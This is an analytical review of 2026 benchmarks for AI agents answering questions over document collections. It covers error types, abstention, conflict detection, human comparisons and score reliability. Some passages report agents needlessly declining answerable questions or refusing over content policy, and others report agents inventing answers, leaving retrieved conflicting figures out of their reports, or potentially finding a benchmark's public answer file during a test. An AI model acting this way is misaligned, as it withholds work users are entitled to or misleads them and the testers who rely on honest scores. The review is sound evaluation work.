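In June 2026, running out of budget contributed to GPT-5.5's failure on 89 questions, which is 24.6% of all questions and 54% of the 164 it failed. The share of all questions was at most 1.1% for the two DeepSeek models and 69.6% for the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Running out of budget therefore depends on how a model works as well as how strong it is. A model can avoid this error by answering sooner but still get the question wrong.

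The five strongest models hallucinated on under 12% of the questions, and the small models on about 40%. Part of this gap exists because small models fail more questions. A model with 60% accuracy that hallucinated on 12% of the questions would have hallucinated in 30% of its failures. For a small model that fails nearly every question, the share would be a little over 40% of its failures. The hallucination category also includes forgetting an earlier finding, so these figures don't measure only made-up information.

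The researchers conclude that agents struggle mainly with finding and applying evidence, not with computation. But their error categories don't test this well, because none covers calculation errors, so an answer of 151% instead of 51% has to be counted as another kind of error.

### Why the shares can't be compared

The three benchmarks differ in who sorted the errors, what they counted and which mistakes their tests allowed.

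| | *OfficeQA Pro* | MADQA | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sorted the errors | Researchers, who describe typical cases | A program, using the cited pages | Researchers, using the agents' traces |
| What a percentage refers to | Very few percentages given | Wrong answers, each in one category | All questions, including those answered correctly |
| Parsing errors | A category of their own | Spread over other categories | Not tested |
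| Calculation errors | A category of their own | Usually counted as misreading | Spread over other categories |
| Exhausted budgets | Described as a result of repeated checking | Hidden, because agents must answer at the last step | A category of their own |

Parsing errors show how much these choices matter. They are prominent in OfficeQA Pro, where agents working from PDFs had to read the scans themselves. MADQA's agents searched a machine-made transcript and then looked at images of the pages. If a garbled name in the transcript makes the search miss a page, the program records a wrong document or a wrong page, whereas it records a misreading if the model misreads a digit in the image.

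AGORA's agents worked from converted text, and the builders left out the 31,300 of 764,550 PDF pages (about 4%) on which conversion failed, so its results don't show how common parsing errors would be in an office.

Each benchmark could also label the same run differently. If an agent used all its steps looking for the second permit report and then gave the total from the first, MADQA would record a misreading. AGORA's annotators might record incomplete inspection, an exhausted budget or both. Databricks would probably call it a retrieval failure. To compare the benchmarks properly, someone would have to label a sample of traces from all three under one set of rules.

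### How the mix changes as models improve

The comparison is safer within MADQA, which applies one rule to every agent. The weakest model mostly gave up, somewhat stronger ones mostly used the wrong documents, and the best agents more often failed after citing a correct page. GLM-4.6V Flash missed the document on 36.0% of the questions, about two-thirds of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed it on 4.0%, about a fifth of its errors, and misread a page on 8.6%.

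Claude's misreading rate was below the 11.1% average for all 17 agents. Its rate of missed documents was much further below the average of 13.7%, so misreadings make up a larger share of its remaining errors. That larger share doesn't mean that stronger models read worse.

Not every model fits the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the document on 21.4% of the questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was relatively good at finding pages and weaker at reading them. Another exception is GPT-5.5, the second-best model on AGORA, where most of its failures involved an exhausted budget.

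*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* concludes both that retrieval is "largely solved" for the top systems and that it remains the main bottleneck. Which of these seemingly conflicting conclusions holds depends partly on whether finding the wrong page counts as a retrieval failure. Claude's wrong pages and refusals make up roughly 6% of the questions. If most of these are wrong pages, counting them brings its search failures to about 10%, slightly more than its misreadings. Some of the misreadings are also probably multi-hop questions for which it found only part of the evidence. By March 2026, the best agents could usually find the right document, but saying they had solved retrieval is too strong.

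### Questions the collection can't answer

OfficeQA Pro, MADQA and AGORA contain only questions that have an answer, and MADQA tells its agents that the answer is "definitely in the documents". An agent gains nothing by admitting that it doesn't know, while a guess may be right, so these benchmarks can't show whether an agent would notice that information is missing.

In one OfficeQA Pro experiment, models that had no documents could answer almost nothing correctly, but they declined only 10–15% of the questions. They seem to have given wrong figures for most of the others. This is weak evidence that they would invent an answer if they were free to decline, because their instructions said that they must always provide one.

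*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models abstain when a question can't be answered. It took science and mathematics questions and deleted the information before the final question, so that they could not be solved. A response counted as an abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. The paper reported that reasoning models failed on unanswerable questions. Those models are now well over a year old, and the test gave them the whole problem at once. An agent searching a large collection also has to decide whether the information is missing or whether it hasn't found it yet.

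A newer test on an invented company's files gave much better results. In May 2026, Sun and colleagues tested keyword search, vector search and an agent with command-line tools, all using GPT-5.4 to write the answers. The test included 20 questions whose answers were not in the files, and all three systems identified all 20 as unanswerable.

That is encouraging, but with only 20 questions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. A system could also score 100% on these questions by always replying that the information was missing. The three systems clearly didn't do that, since they answered between 51% and 69% of all the questions correctly. But their scores don't separate wrong answers from needless refusals on the questions that had answers.

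*Beyond Top-K* (2026) reports both kinds of mistake in a test of 51 questions about one document. Five of the questions had no answer in the document.

| System | Answered, out of 5 unanswerable questions | Declined, out of 46 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 4 | 11 |
| Hybrid search | 3 | 12 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 2 | 7 |
| READ | 2 | 1 |
| Agentic RAG | 0 | 8 |
| Plain text matching (naive-grep) | 0 | 0 |

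With vector search, the model answered four of the five questions that had no answer and declined eleven that had one. With agentic RAG, it never invented an answer to those five, but it declined eight questions it should have answered, so the paper describes agentic RAG as simply reticent. Plain text matching was the only method that led to neither mistake.

One possible explanation is that plain matching returns nothing when the words are absent, which is a clear signal. Vector search always returns the closest passages, however irrelevant, and a model may mistake them for evidence. With only five questions, one different answer would change a system's rate by 20 points, so the order of the systems is uncertain. Still, the contrast with Sun and colleagues' results suggests that how often systems invent answers varies a good deal with the model and the search method.

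Larger tests of this kind are easiest to build from generated records, because it is hard to prove that a fact appears nowhere in a real archive of 89,000 pages. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) generates a fictional company and computes every expected answer from the records that the agent can access. The same method could confirm that an answer is missing.

### Sources that disagree

When a figure has been superseded, an agent can follow a rule to decide which number to use. But two company files may give different revenue for the same year with nothing to show which is right. A careful analyst would report the disagreement. OfficeQA Pro and AGORA can't reward an agent for doing so, because they accept a single answer to each question.

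Sun and colleagues wrote 20 questions about conflicting documents, which they made by copying a file and changing some of its facts. The system with keyword search answered 90% correctly, the agent 80% and the system with vector search 60%. They found 82.5%, 72.5% and 55.0% of the necessary documents, respectively, so many of the failures may have come from missing one of the documents rather than from choosing poorly between them.

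These questions point the system towards the disputed fact. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice a conflict that nobody has pointed out. They used 11 tasks in which an agent reviews a company's documents before a deal and writes a report on any warning signs. They created 73 conflicts by changing a recurring number in some of the files. The agents received only the ordinary instructions. To pass, a report had to flag the discrepancy and describe the numbers accurately.

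The researchers ran three lower-cost models twice each, for a total of 438 chances to find a conflict. Working alone, the agents retrieved both conflicting numbers in 50.2% of cases but flagged the conflict in only 16.2%. Even when both numbers had appeared in an agent's context window, the agent failed to report the conflict at least two-thirds of the time. Only 18.3% of the finished reports contained both numbers, and the rest gave one number or neither.

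The models behind this average differ widely. GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved both numbers in 69.9% of cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in only 21.2%, yet each flagged 15.8% of the conflicts. Haiku thus reported about three-quarters of the pairs it retrieved, and Luna less than a quarter. Some of this difference may reflect how the models search. Numbers in search excerpts also counted as retrieved, so a model that pulls in many excerpts can retrieve both numbers without attending to either.

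Zhang and colleagues also tested a setup in which a lead agent assigned parts of the collection to worker agents and wrote the report from their findings, without opening the files itself. The workers retrieved both numbers more often, in 68.7% of cases, but the reports flagged only 13.2% of the conflicts. The workers passed on both numbers for just 35.2% of the pairs they had retrieved. This is understandable, since a revenue figure looks unremarkable to a worker who has not seen the conflicting one.

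A system that split the files between workers flagged 34.2% of the conflicts when one worker had read both numbers, compared with 22.5% for an agent working alone on the same cases. When different workers had read the two numbers, the system flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the lone agent. Splitting the files seems to help when the conflicting documents stay with one worker and to hurt when they don't. However, the agents' own searches determined which cases fell into each group, so this wasn't a clean experiment.

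Results were best when the lead agent could read files itself and choose whether to delegate, but it still flagged only 24.2% of the conflicts. These figures come from numbers planted in only 11 tasks, and the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. The instructions may also matter, since a report on warning signs has many other things to cover. An agent told to compare every repeated figure would probably find more of the conflicts, though it might then be overloaded like the agents that had to check every figure for revisions.

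## How do agents compare with people, and how well do they search?

An agent that scores 60% may be better or worse than the person who would otherwise do the work. People and agents answered the same questions on three benchmarks. Agents did better than people on OfficeQA, worse on AGORA and equally well on MADQA.

| | OfficeQA, March 2026 | AGORA, June 2026 | MADQA, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
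| Questions | 30 | 40 | 500 |
| People | Three annotators who had worked on the benchmark | Graduate researchers | Annotators |
| Search tool | Keyword search on a public archive site | Text search in a code editor | The agents' own keyword search |
| Average time per question | 31.4 minutes | Not reported | 3.3 minutes |
| People's score | 34.6% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Agents' score | 50.0% (average of three) | 60.0% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 82.2% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

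### Three tests of people

The OfficeQA questions were a random sample from the full set, which includes easy questions. The three agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 15.4 minutes per question with the same PDFs people used. With parsed text, they took 3.5 minutes and averaged 56.7% accuracy. *OfficeQA Pro* concludes that agents are consistently faster and more accurate than people.

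The accuracy result depends heavily on one annotator. In the paper's chart of individual scores, one person got about 10%, so the other two must have averaged about 47%, only one question in 30 behind the agents. Rounding doesn't explain the low score, because that person reached only about 21% even with a 5% tolerance. With three people, we can't tell which score is typical. The difference in speed is more convincing, especially since people took even longer in an earlier sample that Databricks reported, averaging 50 minutes per question.

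On 40 AGORA questions, people answered 33 correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 24. These are the questions on which Guo and colleagues checked the gold answers. They drew five from each field, keeping each model's score close to its score on the full benchmark. The people searched the same converted text as the agents and could use the same search program. With so few questions, the true gap could be from about 3 to 42 percentage points. Results for single fields mean very little because each question is worth 20 points.

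MADQA came closest to giving people and agents the same tools, but people could also turn the pages of a document, while agents saw only the five pages that each search returned. Turning pages probably helped people answer questions that need several pages of one document, on which they scored 79.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.8%. On questions that span several documents, people scored 72.0%, Gemini 73.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 82.0%.

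### Why the results disagree

One reason is that the benchmarks are difficult in different ways. People who were given the right pages answered 99.4% of MADQA's questions correctly, but only 51.1% of the OfficeQA sample. MADQA's answers are mostly words or figures that a person can copy from the page, while many OfficeQA questions require a long calculation. The 51.1% may be slightly too high, because the annotators had already tried the same 30 questions with the full archive.

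The OfficeQA annotators most often failed by choosing a figure that was nearly right, such as total public debt securities instead of total interest-bearing public debt. They also gave answers in the wrong units and made typing errors, such as 0.8525 for 0.88525. The agents calculated with code and never made such typing errors, but they sometimes misread the PDFs or refused to answer because of a content policy, which the annotators never did.

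Strict marking can help explain why people did worse on OfficeQA than on MADQA, where a judge accepts different wordings. But AGORA also requires an exact number, so strict marking can't explain why people did better on it than on OfficeQA. The people tested on AGORA could search and copy the text, whereas many OfficeQA pages were scans. They may also have been more used to this kind of calculation than the OfficeQA annotators were.

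Time may also affect the comparison. The OfficeQA annotators knew they were being timed and had to finish each question in one sitting. Guo and colleagues don't say how long their researchers took, but the agents had at most an hour per question. GPT-5.5 often ran out of time or context on AGORA, so a longer limit might have narrowed its gap with people.

The choice of questions also favoured people in two of the tests, because AGORA and MADQA selected questions partly for being hard for models, but not for being hard for people. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92.2% of a sample of AGORA's discarded questions, so it would score about 76% on an equal mix of kept and discarded questions. We don't know how people would do on the discarded ones.

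These tests therefore can't show whether agents are now better than people at document work in general. They also didn't include the people a company would most likely rely on, such as an accountant who has used the same archive for ten years and knows which tables are reliable and where the corrections appear. None of the participants could be expected to know this about every file. A more useful comparison would give the same experts a sample from each benchmark, with the same time limit and the same converted files as the agents.

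### The same score with different mistakes

People and Gemini 3 Pro had the same overall score on MADQA but often failed on different questions. People solved 54 questions that Gemini missed, and Gemini solved 53 that people missed. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy.

People and agents mostly succeeded on the same questions. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* published counts that imply both solved about 360 of the 500 questions and both failed about 33. Its claim that they "succeed on largely different questions" is therefore misleading, since they differed mainly in which questions they failed. The kappa for agreement between people and agents is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often two people would agree with each other.

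If someone could always choose the correct answer when a person and an agent disagreed, the combined score would be about 93%, which is a good reason to try having people and agents check each other's work. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because a reviewer would sometimes choose the wrong answer and would miss errors when both gave the same wrong answer.

Many of the people's mistakes were lapses of attention. One person was asked which types of pants a dress code did not allow and listed the permitted ones. Another gave the second-largest penalty in a court case instead of the largest. A third, asked about a water-related act, took "act" to mean a deed instead of a law and answered that Pennsylvania had opened a bridge. Another found a sodium test result but missed the normal range, which was on a separate page.

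These mistakes complicate the 99.4% result. The paper attributes the gap of nearly 18 points between the best search scores and the score with the right pages to failed retrieval. But on 9.4% of the questions, people cited at least one correct page and still answered wrong, and these cases make up more than half of their errors. Some people, like the one with the sodium result, had found only part of the evidence, while others misread the right page. Giving people the right pages removes the need to search, but it also leaves them less text to misread.

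### Measuring search effort

Two agents can have the same accuracy even if one searches twice and the other nine times. MADQA therefore also measures how an agent's success varies with its effort, counted in steps such as searches. Sort the *N* questions from the fewest steps to the most. Let *y*ⱼ be 1 if the agent answered the *j*th question correctly and 0 if it didn't, and let *ȳ* be its average accuracy. The cumulative difference curve starts at *D*₀ = 0, and after *k* questions its value is

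*D*ₖ = (*y*₁ − *ȳ*) + (*y*₂ − *ȳ*) + … + (*y*ₖ − *ȳ*).

The curve rises where the agent does better than its average and falls where it does worse. The Kuiper statistic is the distance between the curve's highest and lowest points:

*K* = max *D*ₖ − min *D*ₖ.

Suppose an agent answers three of six questions correctly, so *ȳ* = 0.5. Each correct answer raises the curve by 0.5 and each wrong answer lowers it by 0.5.

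| Outcomes, from least to most effort | Curve | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

In the first case, all the short searches succeeded and all the long ones failed. In the second, success was only weakly related to effort. The paper treats a low *K* as better because a high *K* can mean that an agent puts most of its effort into questions it will get wrong.

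However, a low *K* does not necessarily mean good judgement, since an agent that gets every question wrong has a *K* of 0. An agent with a high *K* may have behaved sensibly. For example, if it answers three easy questions quickly and works longer on three hard ones but gets them wrong, its results in order of effort are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and its *K* is 1.5. The reverse order, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, also gives 1.5, but that agent may be stopping too early. *K* also does not measure total effort. If an agent took ten times as many steps on every question, *K* would stay the same because the order of the questions would not change.

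An agent's accuracy also limits how large *K* can be. The maximum is *Nȳ*(1 − *ȳ*), which occurs when all the correct answers come first or all come last. The last column of the table below gives this maximum for the MADQA results of March 2026. All the models used the standard keyword-search agent.

| Searcher | Accuracy | *K* | Largest possible *K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.2% | 14.6 | 73 |
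| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 25.8 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.6% | 35.1 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 52.6 | 87 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.9% | 73.2 | 111 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 19.5% | 28.6 | 78 |

GPT-4.1 Nano has a lower *K* than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it failed about four-fifths of the questions and often gave up, so its lower *K* isn't a sign of good planning.

People have the lowest *K* in the study. If effort and success were unrelated, chance alone would give a *K* of about 11 for 500 questions at their level of accuracy. Their result is close to that, so the number of searches a person made is a poor predictor of whether their answer was right. But people were right on 86% of the questions they answered in under a minute and only 68% of those that took more than ten minutes.

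### The first query and the ones after it

The paper's main evidence that people plan better is that they answered about 50% of the questions correctly on their first query, compared with about 12% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini needed about nine steps to match people's final accuracy.

The first queries were much closer in quality; people's found a correct document about 80% of the time and Gemini's about 70%. The 12% figure may therefore greatly understate how well Gemini plans. A person who found the right document could turn to the right page without searching again, but an agent needed another query. Gemini may also have searched again to check an answer it had already found.

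How the builders counted steps could also explain part of the gap. In the agent's published procedure, giving the answer takes one step. If the comparison counts that step, an agent limited to one step must answer without searching. Gemini's 12% would then be a guessing rate, and it falls within the 9–15% that other models scored without seeing any documents.

Strong and weak models differ more clearly in what they do after a failed search. When the first query missed the right document, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro eventually found it in more than 90% of cases, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12% for GPT-4.1 Nano.

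Better agents also changed their queries more. The researchers represented each query as a list of numbers, as vector search does, and measured the change between consecutive queries as 1 minus their cosine similarity, which they call drift. A drift of 0 means the two queries have the same representation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.38 per step, and GPT-4.1 Nano averaged 0.10. For the Minnesota permit question, switching from "excess permit revenue" to "building permit surpluses" would be a useful change, while adding the word "total" would probably return much the same pages.

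Drift was strongly correlated with accuracy, but this doesn't prove that changing queries more causes better results. A strong model may choose better synonyms and also read the pages more accurately. A query about something irrelevant would also have high drift, but it would find nothing useful. A direct test would tell one model to vary its queries more and see whether its accuracy improves.

### Do agents search by brute force?

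The paper concludes that the best agents use brute-force search to compensate for weak planning. "Brute force" here probably means trying one query after another without a good plan, since the standard agent sees very little of the collection. It can make at most nine searches before it has to answer, and each search returns five pages, so it sees at most 45 of the 18,619 pages.

The AGORA results seem to support this. Most correct answers came from runs with a small or moderate number of turns, while the longest runs mostly ended in wrong answers. Guo and colleagues suggest that agents in long runs have lost their way and rarely recover.

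Hard questions could produce the same pattern even if an agent planned well, because they take longer and are more likely to end in failure, while an agent that finds the answer early has no reason to continue. People showed a similar pattern on MADQA. Searching more isn't necessarily a bad strategy, since Gemini 3.1 Pro typically made nearly three times as many tool calls as GPT-5.5 in its correct AGORA runs and had the higher overall score. To separate poor planning from hard questions, researchers could run an agent many times on the same question and check whether its longer runs fail more often.

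The clearest example of waste in MADQA is a method called a recursive language model. It stores the whole collection as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to split it up and send parts to other model calls. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this method processed more than 270 million input tokens and cost about $850 for the 500 questions. It scored 70.5%, ten points lower than the same model with keyword search.

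Even this method used only about 540,000 tokens per question, or roughly 4% of the collection's length. Its results are another example of why *K* is a poor measure of efficiency. With Gemini 3 Pro, the recursive method had the best *K* of any agent in the study (22.9, where lower is better), slightly ahead of keyword search (25.8), but its accuracy was eight points lower.

Counting steps can also make an efficient program look wasteful or a slow one look efficient. On OfficeQA Pro in March 2026, the GPT-5.4 agent converted PDFs page by page, which the paper describes as brute force. But it processed many pages with each command and finished about 2.4 times as fast as the agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, though it was less accurate.

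In *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections*, a conference talk about MADQA, Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2026) say that the best agents match people's accuracy but work "5 times less efficiently". Any such ratio depends on how effort is measured. People needed fewer queries than agents on MADQA, but agents took half as long as people on OfficeQA's PDFs. A company would probably care more about time and money per correct answer than about the number of queries.

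The limit on steps can also change which model comes first. Gemini 3 Pro led MADQA when agents had up to ten steps, but with three or fewer it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that needs answers within seconds might therefore do better with the second-placed model. The paper recommends reporting accuracy at several limits, which would show these changes in ranking.

### Do newer models search more efficiently?

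*OfficeQA Pro* tested older and newer models in the same research agent, with the same parsed text and search tools, which allows a limited comparison. The results date from March 2026.

| Older model → newer model | Accuracy | Average tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 46.6% → 57.1% | 27.5 → 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 39.1% → 51.9% | 31.2 → 69.2 |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.4 | 45.1% → 51.1% | 60.1 → 104.8 |
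| Gemini 3 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 42.9% → 42.9% | 95.1 → 25.7 |

Three of the four newer models were more accurate but made many more tool calls. Only Gemini became clearly more efficient, reaching the same accuracy with about a quarter of the calls. Its average time also fell from 28.9 minutes to 2.6, and its cost from $5.94 to $1.13 per question.

The extra calls may have been worthwhile for the Claude and GPT models, since the newer versions answered more questions correctly. But when the agent received its tables in Markdown, Opus 4.6 no longer outscored Opus 4.5, though it still made nearly twice as many calls (56.4 to 29.9). More searching is thus not always necessary or sufficient for a newer model to score higher.

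Databricks saw parsing loops in Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, which shows that later models can still waste effort, but not whether they choose their searches well. A better test would run successive models on the same converted files at several step limits and compare how many questions each answered correctly within each limit.

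## How far can a benchmark score be trusted beyond the benchmark?

A benchmark score measures how one agent did on one set of questions at one time. People use it to predict how the agent will do on other questions, and usually on other documents too. The prediction becomes less reliable the more those questions and documents differ from the ones in the benchmark.

### Sampling error

If Databricks had written a different 133 questions of the same kind, Claude Opus 4.6 would probably not have solved exactly 64 of them again. For an agent that solves a share *p* of *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

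1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

Claude's 48.1% on *OfficeQA Pro* in March 2026 therefore has a margin of about 8.5 points, or a range of roughly 40% to 57%. On the 90 questions of V2, a score of 60% has a margin of about 10 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions. Running the same questions again helps less, because it reduces only the random variation between attempts, not the variation due to which questions the builders happened to write.

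Two systems' margins can overlap even when one system is clearly better, because both answered the same questions. Questions that both solved or both failed don't help to separate them. If agent A alone solved *b* questions and agent B alone solved *c*, then chance is an unlikely explanation for A's lead when

*b* − *c* > 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*).

A lead of 17 questions is therefore clear only if the agents disagreed on 75 questions or fewer. Builders seldom publish the number of disagreements, but we can make a rough guess from MADQA's results, where pairs of models with similar accuracy had a kappa of about 0.43. The table assumes the same kappa for every pair.

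| Comparison | Lead | Clear if they disagree on at most | Likely disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro, PDFs: Claude Opus 4.6 over GPT-5.4 | 16 of 133 | 66 | about 37 |
| OfficeQA Pro, parsed text: GPT-5.4 over Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 of 133 | 2 | about 37 |
| V2: GPT-5.6 Sol with Toast 1 over Claude Fable 5 in Genie | 9 of 90 | 21 | about 24 |
| AGORA: Gemini 3.1 Pro over GPT-5.5 | 17 of 362 | 75 | about 101 |
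| MADQA: Gemini 3 Pro over Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 of 500 | 16 | about 86 |
| MADQA: Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5 | 22 of 500 | 125 | about 92 |

Only the first and last of these leads look secure. Chance could explain GPT-5.4's three-question lead on parsed text even if the two agents disagreed on only three questions, the fewest that could produce that lead. Chance could also explain Parsewise's one-question lead over Fable 5, however their answers overlapped.

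The top of the AGORA ranking is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues report that the ranking stays the same when they leave out the 26 questions that at least six of the eight models solved. But this check could not have changed the order of the top two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Both had solved all 26 questions, so Gemini's lead stayed at 17 questions.

MADQA's published margins of error look too narrow. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* reports Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 82.2% ± 2.0 and calls the margin a confidence interval, but with 500 questions, the 95% margin from sampling alone is 3.4 points. The same agent's Doc F1 is reported as 90.2% ± 1.3, and that margin matches a single standard error, √(0.902 × 0.098 / 500), which is the formula above without the 1.96. The accuracy margins are slightly larger than this formula gives, presumably because they also include the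 judge's mistakes. If they are single standard errors too, the 95% margin for Gemini's accuracy is about 3.9 points.

Even that may be too small, because the formula treats the questions as independent. MADQA has nearly three questions per document, and an agent that can't read a file may fail all the questions about it.

### Answers that are already public

Databricks published OfficeQA's questions, reference answers and source documents on GitHub, so a model could learn the answers from its training data, or an agent could find them with a web search during the test.

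In March 2026, the leading models could answer at most three of the 133 OfficeQA Pro questions exactly without documents, so memory could have added very little to their scores. But the closed-book filter, which removes questions that models can answer from memory, becomes less effective with each new model, and a model trained after that date may have seen the answer file.

MADQA's documents were public before the test existed, and more of its answers are within reach of memory. GPT-5 knew, for instance, that the restaurant Chicken Annie's Original dates from 1934. The builders estimate that GPT-5 could answer 11.8% of the questions from knowledge instead of chance. That doesn't mean its score of 77.7% is 11.8 points too high, because an agent would have found many of those answers anyway. Suppose the remembered answers are no easier to find than the rest, and GPT-5 would score *t* without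 its memory. Then

*t* + 0.118(1 − *t*) = 0.777,

which gives a *t* of about 74.7%. Memory would have added 3 points. The same calculation gives about 2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, so memory probably did little to change the order of the two models. The estimate leaves out any help that partial knowledge gives during a search.

Finding the answers online could have a much larger effect, because a single file contains all of them. *OfficeQA Pro* reports that in the March 2026 tests, none of the models that answered in a single call with web search referred to this public file. The paper does not report whether the agents, which also had web search, referred to it. The agents scored between 18% and 67%, so it is unlikely that any of them used the file throughout. An agent could still have found a few answers without a visible effect on its score.

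Databricks suggests that the models missed the file partly because they were poor at searching. If so, the risk that agents find it grows as they get better at searching. Testers can't disconnect the agents from the web, since some questions need a value from it. Blocking the pages that carry the dataset would help, as would searching every trace for those pages' addresses.

AGORA's agents had no internet access, which prevents this kind of leak but not memorization. Guo and colleagues warn that future models may have absorbed more of the documents in training, and suggest using their pipeline to build new collections. V2's corpus was new to the teams that first used it in June 2026. Databricks has since published V2's questions and parsed documents, and recommends it as a test set for people who develop their agents on OfficeQA Pro. That works as long as developers don't tune their agents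 on V2 as well.

Another defence is to keep the tasks private. In November 2026, Google DeepMind and the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark with 200 private tasks (Artificial Analysis, *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark*, 2026). Nobody can look up the answers, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes either. The tasks also aren't fully secret, because testing a hosted model means sending them to the company that made it.

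New questions about the same documents can show whether an old test has leaked. If an agent does much worse on new questions that are no harder, it has probably seen the old ones. This comparison can detect only severe leaks when the tests are small. With 133 old questions and 70 new ones, for example, a drop of less than about 14 points could be chance.

### Do results carry over to other documents?

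AGORA offers the broadest comparison, and its ranking of models changes across its eight professional fields. Guo and colleagues conclude that the ability to reason over documents does not transfer between fields, but some of these changes, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's fourth place in finance, could easily be due to chance.

With only 29 to 71 questions per field, a model that was equally good in all eight fields would still have a gap of about 21 points, on average, between its best and worst field scores. The gap was 25 points for GPT-5.5 and 31 for Gemini, so much of the variation between fields could be noise.

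Gemini's lead over GPT-5.5 in business is too large for that explanation, even with eight fields to choose from. A company that handles mostly business documents would have reason to prefer Gemini in that setup. But it should still test both, because GPT-5.5 did much better on a sample of these questions in a different harness.

Databricks built V2 to find out whether progress on the Treasury Bulletins carries over to another archive. Four models have scores on both OfficeQA Pro and V2: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. They average 64.5% on OfficeQA Pro in Moonshot AI's July 2026 model card, *Kimi K3*. In Databricks' tests from the same summer, they averaged 37.5% on V2 when run in their makers' harnesses.

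The 27-point drop may partly reflect differences in testing rather than a failure to generalize, because two different companies ran the tests and may have prepared the documents differently. Fable 5's score on OfficeQA Pro differed by 12 points between testers, from 69.9% in Moonshot's table to 57.9% in what the blog Agentpedia describes as a vision-based evaluation by Databricks. Fable 5 scored 45% in Databricks' test on V2, and the 13-point drop between the two Databricks figures is just within the margin of error.

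V2's questions are also harder, since they draw on more than three times as many documents on average. An agent would score lower on V2 even if its skills transferred perfectly, so it is more useful to compare improvements than scores. If Databricks ran the March 2026 models on V2, we could see whether Fable 5's gain over Opus 4.6 is about as large there as on OfficeQA Pro. A much smaller gain on V2 would suggest that some of the progress was specific to the Treasury Bulletins.

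Stanford's team tuned its agent on OfficeQA and then won the Grounded Reasoning Cup, which is some evidence that improvements on a benchmark carry over. But the competition's conditions also helped, so the tuning may explain only part of the agent's lead over ordinary setups.

Results on less similar tests are harder to predict. Moonshot's model card includes SpreadsheetBench 2, which tests spreadsheet work, and APEX-Agents, which covers tasks from banking, law and consulting. The table compares the same four American models with the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

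| Benchmark, July 2026 | Average of the four models | GLM-5.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro | 64.5% | 41.4% | 23.1 |
| APEX-Agents | 40.3% | 35.6% | 4.7 |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | 32.0% | 28.1% | 3.9 |

GLM-5.2 came last on all three, but by different margins. Someone who saw only the OfficeQA Pro result would expect GLM-5.2 to be far less useful for office work than the other two results suggest. The software may account for part of the gap, since Mistral got 51.9% from the same model with its own tools.

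Absolute scores carry over even less well than rankings. On GDP.pdf, a test built on dense professional documents, Fable 5 scored 29.8%, according to Agentpedia, about half the lower of its two scores on OfficeQA Pro. A statement that an agent "answers 60% of document questions correctly" therefore means little without the name of the test.

### Recent scores and remaining headroom

Scores on OfficeQA Pro have risen quickly. In March 2026, Databricks' research agent scored 46.6% with Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models when OfficeQA appeared in December 2025, and 57.1% with Opus 4.6. In July, Moonshot reported 69.9% for Fable 5. This second gain is less certain than the first because the tester changed as well as the model.

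The scores from the December 2025 launch are a poor starting point for a trend. Databricks has since updated the agents, revised some questions and moved its main results to the harder subset. A graph that joins the launch scores to later ones would make these changes look like changes in the models.

| Benchmark | Score | System | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA Pro | 69.9% | Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 |
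| OfficeQA Pro V2 | 70% | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Toast 1 | August 2026 |
| MADQA | 82.2% | Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 |
| AGORA | 59.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 2026 |
| MKA | 57% | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 |

All these results except MKA's predate the current models, so they probably understate what agents can now do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in reasoning and vision, both of which matter for reading scanned tables.

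The highest score an agent can reach may be below 100%, which would leave less room for improvement. If Parsewise is right that 15 of OfficeQA Pro's gold answers are out of date, an agent that always used the newest figure could be marked correct on at most 118 of the 133 questions, or 89%. Fable 5 would then be 19 points below the maximum instead of 30. As agents get close to that level, some could start to rank higher because their errors happen to match errors in the gold answers.

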